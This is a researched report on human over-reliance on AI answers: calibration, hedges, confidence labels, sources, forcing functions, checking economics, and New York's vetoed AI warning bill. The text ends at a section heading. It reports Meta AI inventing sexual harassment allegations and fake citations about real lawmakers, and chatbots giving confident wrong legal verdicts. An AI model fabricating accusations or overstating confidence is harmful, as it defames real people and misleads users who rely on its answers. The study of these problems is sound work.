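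A well-calibrated tool may still not help users decide which answers to check. If this one displayed 70% beside every answer, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, because 139 of the 200 answers are right. But like a general disclaimer, the 70% would not distinguish one answer from another, so researchers also measure discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The tool in the table scores about 0.65, and correcting the displayed percentages would not change that, because the answers would still rank in the same order.

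### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues used both measures to compare models' internal confidence, which came from word probabilities, with users' confidence in the models' answers. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 to exam-style multiple-choice questions, or from GPT-4o to trivia questions. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that each of the model's answers was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence.

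In the first experiment, people read the models' normal explanations. In the second, the researchers had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, such as "I am not sure the answer is [B] because...". They assigned the confidence levels at random, then looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" for 65% to 75%, and "sure" for above 75%.

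| Measure and model | Model's internal confidence | People who read normal explanations | People who read matching wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error in points, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| Calibration error in points, PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| Calibration error in points, GPT-4o | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
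| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With normal explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. Matching the wording to that confidence closed between about a third and nearly two-thirds of the gap in discrimination between people and the models. This probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.65 and calibration error was 20 points, both still better than with normal explanations. The researchers also chose an unusually large number of questions on which the models' confidence was low. On everyday questions that a model mostly gets right, there would be fewer errors for the wording to reveal.

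Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging them. The full explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest replies had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Discrimination was 0.54 with the full explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies, a difference that could easily be chance. A consultant who asks a chatbot to expand on a doubtful claim may therefore become more convinced of it without learning anything about whether it is true.

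Although the matching wording improved people's judgment, it did not help them choose correct answers more often on the multiple-choice questions, because they knew too little about the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can find a better one, by knowing the subject or looking it up.

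### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most participants also saw answers from what they believed was an AI search engine. These answers were adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. One group saw plain answers. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

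| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right answers | Willingness to use the system, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

Only the first-person hedging group differed significantly from the plain-answer group in agreement and accuracy, and Kim and colleagues conclude that impersonal hedges have weaker effects. But the two hedging groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, and comparing hedged with unhedged answers within each group suggests that impersonal hedges had the larger effect. When the AI was wrong, an impersonal hedge raised accuracy from 33% to 48%, while a first-person hedge raised it from 44% to 52%. The first-person group was already more accurate on wrong answers that had no hedge. This suggests that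 first-person hedges worked partly as a general disclaimer, by making people who saw "I'm not sure" on some answers warier of all of them.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. It could help only by making people more cautious, which was worthwhile because the AI was wrong half the time. People with no AI did best. When the AI was right, accuracy fell from 95% to 83% with an impersonal hedge and from 92% to 89% with a first-person one. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly cast doubt on good answers. Hedges that followed the model's confidence should do better, but this experiment did not test any.

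### Accurate and misleading confidence labels

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested both accurate and misleading confidence labels in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. The label was accurate on eight puzzles (high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice), misleading on seven (the reverse), and medium on five.

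When the label matched whether the advice was right, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers (95% interval 18 to 23). When the label was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points (interval 0 to 4), and it fell on puzzles where wrong advice came with high confidence. Misleading labels also made people follow wrong advice more often and right advice less often. Fregosi and colleagues measured automation bias as the ratio of right answers people gave up after wrong advice to right answers they kept. This ratio was 0.14 when the wrong advice had a low-confidence label and 0.46 when it had a high-confidence label. They also measured the ratio of wrong answers people failed to correct after right advice to wrong answers they corrected. This was 0.53 with a high-confidence label and 5.96 with a low-confidence one, so people mostly ignored right advice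 labeled low-confidence.

These results show that people follow the labels, but the 20 points and the 2 points don't measure the effects of a well-calibrated and a badly calibrated tool. Even a perfectly calibrated tool is wrong on one in ten of the answers it marks as 90% likely to be right, and each of those labels would count as misleading here. The 20-point gain comes only from puzzles where the label pointed the right way, and no real tool's labels always do. The two sets also contained different puzzles, always in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

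Villavicencio and colleagues tested signals more like those in real tools. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o, half of which were wrong. They did not choose the answers for how good their confidence estimates were. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw no signal. None of the signals reliably improved participants' accuracy. People who saw the highlighting agreed with the AI more often, and those who saw scores for each step did less checking outside the tool, such as searching the internet or opening links. More detailed information about uncertainty apparently reassured some people instead of prompting them to check.

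### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Even without a confidence score, an answer has features that people treat as signs of reliability. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered eight yes-or-no trivia questions with help from a fictional AI that was right on half of them. The researchers gave each of the AI's answers an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. For each question, fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly on their own.

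| What came with the AI's answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. However, people with sources still accepted 68% of the wrong answers.

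Whether to leave out the explanation depends on how often the AI is right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better tool, the explanation would raise overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Current tools are well above that on most questions, so removing explanations to prevent overreliance would probably lower accuracy, unless accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

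Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may also be more likely to click, so the difference may not be purely an effect of reading the sources. The links in this experiment all led to real, relevant pages, but a lawyer who is reassured by an invented case citation and doesn't open it is worse off than one who sees the claim with no citation.

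Contradictions may be another useful clue. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One had more than two-thirds of South Americans living in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally on three questions, so the questions may account for some of the difference. Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest using software to detect and highlight contradictions. That could help readers of a long contract summary, where conflicting sentences may be pages apart.

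### Confident errors, ambiguous words and hesitant products

One objection to answer-specific signals is that the most dangerous errors show no sign of uncertainty. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) asked three chatbots to decide 60 cases in Indian contract law and rate their confidence out of ten. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or more in 31.7% of the cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. The prompt told the chatbots to answer definitively, like a judge of the Supreme Court of India, which may have raised their confidence, though lawyers often ask for a definite answer too.

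An imperfect signal can still make checking more efficient. In the calibration table above, the two lower bands contain half of the answers, and a lawyer who checked them would find 41 of the 61 errors, compared with about 30 in a random half. But the other 20 errors are in the top band, and a high score may discourage people from looking there. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's confidence in their own decisions varied more with the AI's certainty than with whether its advice was correct. Scores are therefore better for deciding what to check first, or most thoroughly, than what to skip, and somebody still has to open every case cited in a court filing, whatever its score.

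People also disagree about what expressions of confidence mean. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so the difference between "pretty" and "fairly" could be chance. The meaning is clear only at the extremes of the scale. Percentages are also interpreted differently. Fregosi and colleagues cite one study that treated 75% as high confidence and another that treated it as medium.

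Some people are unsure what an AI's stated confidence measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". In the researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

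A tool could avoid much of this confusion by using three or four fixed labels and explaining each one with a measured frequency, such as "In our last test, 80% of answers with this label were right". Some readers would still misunderstand the figure, but it would be hard to mistake for a promise that somebody had checked the answer.

Vendors may also worry that customers won't buy a tool that keeps expressing doubt, and some evidence supports this. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the medical search engine, and Fregosi and colleagues' participants rated advice as more useful when it came with high confidence (2.48 out of 4) than with low confidence (1.87). Whether the label suited the advice made much less difference to these ratings (2.21 against 2.09). A company that followed its customers' ratings would therefore make its product sound more confident without improving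 its calibration.

Impersonal hedges, however, did not reduce people's willingness to use the search engine, so the wording may matter more than the admission of doubt. The search engine also hedged half of its answers, far more than a good tool would need to. Confident errors can also drive customers away. A 17-year-old interviewed by Warren and colleagues said that after such an error he would be "very mad" and would probably stop using AI. He was describing a hypothetical situation, and his answer is weak evidence about buyers at law firms. But those buyers have a stronger reason to value warnings about doubtful answers, because courts fine the lawyer, not the software company.

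### A confidence rating in a legal research tool

At least one legal product has offered a signal of this kind. In July 2024 Paxton AI, a start-up that sells legal research software, added a rating of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, according to LawNext's *Paxton AI Releases Benchmarking Data Showing 94% Accuracy* (2024). The company said the rating takes account of the relevance of the context, the evidence provided and the complexity of the query. In its example, a vague request for help with a custody matter in Pennsylvania and New York City received a low rating. The rating rose to medium when the user described the family's situation, and to high when the user asked what courts in each state consider in custody decisions.

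This example suggests that the rating largely reflects how clear the question is. Paxton's *Confidence Indicator*, a help page, says that more specific queries are more likely to receive a high rating, and presents the feature as a guide to improving queries. That is useful, since vague questions do lead to poor answers. But a lawyer's very specific question about a rule that a court overturned last year could receive a high rating and a wrong answer. The company reported 94% accuracy on 1,600 tasks it had selected from a Stanford benchmark, but did not report accuracy at each level of confidence. If answers rated "high" were also right 94% of the time, the rating would not help users find the errors.

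Other legal products rely mainly on sources. Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI in courts* promotes CoCounsel Legal by saying that every answer includes citations and links lawyers can use to check it. Given the trivia experiment, this design is sensible if lawyers open the links. In finance, no generative AI product seems to have a well-documented rating like Paxton's.

No published trial appears to have tested answer-specific signals on practising lawyers or financial professionals. The closest is the trial described earlier in which physicians saw a traffic-light rating for each answer. A large law firm could run its own trial fairly cheaply by hiding the ratings from a random half of its associates for three months, then having librarians look up every citation in both groups' drafts before filing.

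## Pay, feedback and forced checks as alternatives to warnings

A warning or a confidence rating gives people information but lets them decide whether to check the AI's answer. An employer can go further by rewarding accuracy, telling staff when they get something wrong, or using software that withholds the answer until they have thought about the question.

### A reasoning test with an unreliable chatbot

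In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested rewards and feedback in the last of three Wharton School experiments, which had 1,372 participants in total. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

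A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and participants could consult it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
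| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

People opened the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The accuracy figures in the table also include questions where people didn't open it. If wrong advice had no effect on those questions, the 14-point drop in overall accuracy means a drop of about 27 points on the questions where people opened the chatbot.

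Average confidence was 77.0% among people with access to the chatbot and 65.3% among those without it. Assuming the chatbot was right half the time, people with access got about 51% right, so they were overconfident by about 26 percentage points, compared with about 20 for those without access. The confidence of people with access did not fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong advice.

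"Surrender" is a strong word for what the researchers measured. Across the three experiments, people who consulted a wrong chatbot gave its answer 73.2% of the time, and the researchers classed each of these cases as surrender. But many people would have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot. Someone who arrived at 10 cents for the bat-and-ball problem on their own and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm because it compares people with and without the AI.

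People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking (a trait psychologists call need for cognition), were more accurate when the AI was wrong. People with more trust in AI consulted it more often and followed more of its wrong advice. These are correlations, so lowering someone's trust might not make them better at spotting errors.

### Payment, feedback and deadlines

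In the third experiment, about half of the 450 people earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had got it right. The rest received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
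| Right answers when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers on one question without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only questions on which people consulted the chatbot. People were 1.1 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice without the bonus and feedback, and 1.6 times as likely with them. This improvement is about as large as the one Bo and colleagues found with a disclaimer on LSAT questions, but the statistical evidence for it is much stronger. With the bonus and feedback, people rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, which rarely happens with a general disclaimer.

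However, people still followed more than half of the wrong advice. Accuracy without the AI rose by 22 points (last row), which suggests that much of the gain in accuracy came from thinking harder in general.

Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback to the same people, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Feedback may have mattered a lot, because people could learn within a few questions that the chatbot was often wrong. A lawyer or an analyst rarely gets feedback so quickly, and if the tool were right 95% of the time, the feedback would mostly encourage them to keep following it.

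Payment without feedback seems to help less. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that the study's AI almost always got wrong. In some groups, participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

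In the experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, payment reduced requests for AI advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. Right answers rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions people declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%. People with the same stakes but no access to AI declined to answer 41%. An earlier experiment measured confidence, which averaged about 75 out of 100 among people with AI, whether or not they had money at stake. Because the tasks and sums of money differed, feedback may not explain the whole difference from Shaw and Nave's result.

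Low stakes could also make laboratory studies exaggerate the problem. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs, and suggested that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. That explanation is plausible for crowd workers, but lawyers have kept filing invented citations despite the threat of court sanctions.

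In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per question and others unlimited time. The deadline lowered accuracy on questions without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%, partly because the researchers counted timeouts as wrong answers. It barely changed how often people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice (74.6% without a deadline and 72.3% with one).

Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the deadline reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the AI was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Among those who used it once or never, accuracy fell from 51.5% to 34.0%. Since the chatbot was right half the time, its frequent users did slightly better on average under the deadline than people who mostly worked alone. People chose how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests why someone in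 a hurry would keep using an unreliable tool.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similar pattern among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in about 7% of cases, with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger under pressure. Although all of them had made a first estimate before seeing the advice, it led them to overturn 38 correct judgments and only 29 incorrect ones.

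### Making people think before they see the answer

A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick, intuitive judgment and makes a person think before deciding. Doctors' checklists and diagnostic time-outs are examples. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice. Depending on the version, participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for its suggestion, or click a button if they wanted to see it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

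When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and 48% of the time with a forcing function, such as a delay or having to decide first. On these questions, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time without a forcing function and 27% with one, but people without AI did so 49% of the time. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay.

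Over all the questions, including those the AI got right, forcing functions barely changed accuracy, with people picking the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. These averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain on questions it got wrong. A firm whose tool is right more than 75% of the time could lose accuracy by using forcing functions, which would be worthwhile only if preventing an error mattered much more than losing a correct answer.

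The paper also reports a fairly small trade-off with user ratings. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64, but their trust ratings and willingness to use the system did not fall significantly. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust it less.

Forcing functions helped people with a low need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking less, less than they helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 3% to 6% in this group, compared with 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed effortful thinking. The gains in picking the right ingredient alone were closer, at 17 and 21 points respectively, so the disadvantage seems to lie mainly in choosing the replacement, the harder part of the task.

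Other research on having people answer before they see the AI's advice also finds modest benefits. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people without a deadline who saw the advice first were faster but overrelied on it more than those who answered first, and their accuracy was similar. *Who Goes First?* (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read images before or after seeing an AI's findings, and the two procedures took about the same time.

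### Forced checks with language models

A chatbot's reply is often several pages long, so there may be no single answer to withhold. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead had people answer questions about the reply. They gave 214 people five workplace writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o, and put errors into three of them. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

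People who examined assumptions missed the fewest errors, and according to the abstract, this method "most effectively reduced overreliance". But its advantage was significant only over the group that considered changes to the plan, not over the control group. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate feedback than in the control group. A firm should therefore test its questions before making staff answer them. Asking staff which questions they find helpful wouldn't be a good substitute, because participants rated the questions about changing a step as more helpful.

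Su, Rimell and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tried a less intrusive approach in *Who Thinks First?* (2026). They asked 398 people to write an essay about the four-day working week. One group's chatbot offered only guidance until the writer's draft contained a position and a supporting argument, after which it would also write text. Everyone then judged, without AI help, eight AI-written passages, half of which contained errors.

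Compared with people using an ordinary chatbot, those who had to contribute first spent longer on the essay and less time on the passages, with no significant difference in total time. They also judged the passages faster than people whose chatbot unlocked after a matched delay, but were about equally accurate at identifying errors. The timing results are encouraging, but the experiment didn't measure how many AI errors ended up in the essays. The matched-delay group was also recruited later, so that comparison wasn't fully randomised.

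Forcing functions can also backfire. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people assign to language models, cites research in which forcing functions worsened automation bias. It also cites work on alert fatigue among physicians. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model helped critical thinking under time pressure but could harm it when people had enough time. A compulsory delay in access may therefore suit a strategy paper due next month better than a filing due tonight.

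### What employers could copy

Some of these methods would be easy to use in an office. An analyst could write down a valuation before opening the chatbot. A lawyer looking for precedents may have no answer to write down, but could list the legal points the cases need to support.

A firm could also check a random sample of finished work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly proposes that AI companies record defects in randomly selected AI output and when staff found them, though it rates the feasibility as low to moderate. Finding rare errors requires large samples. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated. At that rate, a random sample of 50 sentences would contain no hallucinations almost half the time.

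Planting known errors gives a manager more to measure. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors (29% of the smaller ones and 55% of the largest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. An employer who did this would have to remove every planted error before the work reached a client.

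Telling staff the tool's error rate could help them decide how much to check, if the rate is accurate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told one-tenth of the true rate, it checked far fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. People may behave differently, but an error rate measured on easier work could plausibly mislead them in the same way.

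Some older evidence supports naming one person who answers for mistakes. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) found that people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. Naming someone only assigns blame unless that person has enough time to check the output.

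| Practice | What researchers have tested | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Less overreliance in several experiments, with little or no gain in overall accuracy | That it reduces errors in legal or financial work |
| Checking a random sample | How to estimate an error rate from a sample | That staff check more carefully when they know about the sampling |
| Planting known errors | How many errors reviewers catch | That it makes them better at catching real AI errors |
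| Reporting error rates | Benchmark accuracy shown to physicians, together with a rating of each answer | That a tool's overall error rate alone improves reliance |
| Naming who answers for mistakes | Fewer errors with an older kind of automated aid | That it works for chatbots and long documents |

Immediate feedback has better evidence behind it than most of these practices, but it is hard to provide at work. Sampling and planted errors are probably the closest substitutes, as long as the people who did the checking are told the results.

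### When checking costs more than it saves

Checking AI output takes time, and firms usually buy AI tools to save time. Suppose a research memo takes 120 minutes to write by hand and 20 minutes with AI. If a full check takes 60 minutes, the AI saves 40 minutes. If the check takes more than 100 minutes, writing the memo by hand is faster.

A manager might then want to skip the check and keep the whole saving. Whether that is sensible depends on how many errors the check would catch and what they would cost:

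break-even cost of an error = checking time / (error rate × share of errors caught)

If 10% of the memos contain a serious error and the check catches 80% of those, the break-even point is 60 / (0.10 × 0.80) = 750 minutes, so the check is worth doing if a missed error takes more than twelve and a half hours to put right. If only 1% of the memos contain a serious error, the break-even point rises to 125 hours. Few mistakes in an internal memo do that much damage, but an invented case in a court filing might, once the firm counts the sanctions and the lost client. The firm could reasonably check every filing and only a sample of its internal memos.

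A firm has to check many drafts before it can decide that a tool no longer needs checking. In an example by Lijo, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to fix, and 600 to deal with if nobody catches it, so checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, a firm would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors. It would arguably have to start again for a new version of the model or a different kind of task.

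In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of AI work, at a cost of $86. OpenAI's announcement said that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but Lijo calculates that review time alone limits the speedup with GPT-5 to 3.6 times. *GDPval* estimates a speedup of between 1.12 and 1.39 times when experts also redo the work that fails. Newer models fail less often, so experts have less to redo, but they still need time to read the output carefully.

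These estimates leave out the time managers spend reviewing work by people, which makes AI look worse by comparison. A partner who would have read a junior lawyer's draft anyway, for example, should count only the extra time an AI draft needs. The estimates also make AI look better by leaving out catastrophic mistakes.

Making checks quicker may be more worthwhile than making the AI slightly more accurate. In Lijo's model, people who know the error rate respond to a better tool by checking less, so they finish sooner but let through about as many errors as before, until the tool is accurate enough that they stop checking altogether. If checking becomes easier, they let fewer errors through. A link that opens a court judgment at the quoted paragraph should have this effect. Lijo's experiment didn't test this prediction, but Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which source citations,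 which make answers easier to check, reduced people's reliance on wrong answers.

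## New York's vetoed warning bill and the EU AI Act

Unlike an employer, a legislature can require the same warning for every user. In March 2026, New York's legislature passed bill A 3411-B, which would have required generative AI systems to display a notice that their outputs may be inaccurate. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, accuracy information goes mainly to organisations that use AI in certain high-stakes decisions. For ordinary chatbots, the Act requires only that people know they are dealing with AI.

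### False accusations against New York lawmakers

The bill began with a screenshot that someone sent to the political magazine City & State in April 2024. It showed Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger, describing nonexistent sexual harassment allegations against a state legislator. City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024) reports that when the magazine's journalists entered the names of more than a dozen other lawmakers with the words "sexual harassment", the chatbot invented allegations, investigations and punishments for most of them. In two replies, it said there was no credible evidence of harassment and then described some.

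None of the invented stories the journalists saw included links to sources, and that absence might have alerted a careful reader. But the state attorney general's office, in its own tests, got citations to made-up articles from outlets such as *The New York Times*, according to City & State's *State AG demands answers about Meta AI chatbot's false accusations* (2024).

Two of the falsely accused lawmakers, Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde Vanel, led the legislature's work on technology. They introduced the first version of the bill in May 2024. Vanel's office had checked eight common chatbots and found that only half consistently warned users about errors. He told City & State (*Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session*, 2024) that he wanted developers to keep improving their systems, but also wanted people "to understand that they're not perfect".

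Meta AI apparently already had almost exactly the warning that the first version of the bill required. Meta's spokesman said the company shared information "within the features themselves" that outputs might be inaccurate or inappropriate. The bill might have made that warning more prominent, but it probably would not have prevented the incident that inspired it. A warning also does little to help the person accused, because readers who know a story may be false can still partly believe it.

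### Who had to post the notice, and what it cost to leave it out

The final bill required the "owner, licensee or operator" of a generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice" on the user interface that the outputs may be inaccurate (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*, 2026). The bill didn't prescribe the notice's exact wording or explain what counted as conspicuous. Its definition of generative AI covered images, video and audio as well as text.

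The first draft applied only to systems "designed for use by consumers", according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9450A* (2024). The sponsors dropped that limit before the 2024 session ended, and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that the final bill did not distinguish between consumer and business systems. A law firm that gave its associates an internal research chatbot would therefore probably have had to post the notice too.

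The penalty also changed. In March 2025 the Senate voted 60 to 1 for a version with a penalty of $25 per user or $100,000, whichever was less, for each calendar year, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill* (2025). The final bill set it at $1,000 for each user who did not get the notice, with no stated maximum:

| Users who did not get the notice | Earlier version, per year | Final version |
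|---|---|---|
| 500 (a law firm's internal chatbot) | $12,500 | $500,000 |
| 1 million (a public chatbot) | $100,000 | $1 billion |

The potential for a billion-dollar penalty helps explain why companies that already displayed a notice still opposed the bill, though a penalty that large for a missing warning was never likely. If a court decided that their notice wasn't conspicuous enough, every user could count as a violation. Users could not have sued, because the bill created no private right of action.

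The Assembly passed the final version on 28 January 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411* (2025), and the Senate passed it on 9 March. The bill would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it.

### The governor's objection

Hochul wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI", but that the bill took "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". In her veto statement, quoted in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026), she objected that the notice would also have applied to artistic and expressive content that isn't meant to be factual. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied her about it.

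She had a point about creative tools. Someone who asks for a picture of a dragon learns nothing from a notice that it may be inaccurate. Such notices could also make people start overlooking the important ones sooner.

*S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*, a memo from the Business Council, New York's main business lobby, made a similar objection and proposed limiting the notice to uses with a reasonable risk of harm from deception. It also recommended copying a Colorado provision that waives disclosure where the use of AI is obvious. But Colorado's disclosure tells consumers that they are interacting with AI, so copying it would have removed the part of New York's notice about accuracy.

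In an August 2026 letter asking Hochul to veto the bill, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2026), complained that the words "consistently" and "inappropriate" were vague, though the sponsors had deleted both from the notice requirement more than a year earlier. Its complaint about voice assistants was stronger. The bill required companies to "display" a notice, and it is unclear how a system that only speaks could do that.

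A narrower bill would be hard to write because many people use the same chatbot for poems and for legal research. But lawmakers could exempt products made only for images or fiction and keep the notice on general chatbots. That would answer most of Hochul's objection, though a few novelists using general chatbots would still see a notice they don't need. Vanel told Campbell he hopes to reach a compromise with the governor's office in 2027.

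### Can a state compel companies to admit their AI makes mistakes?

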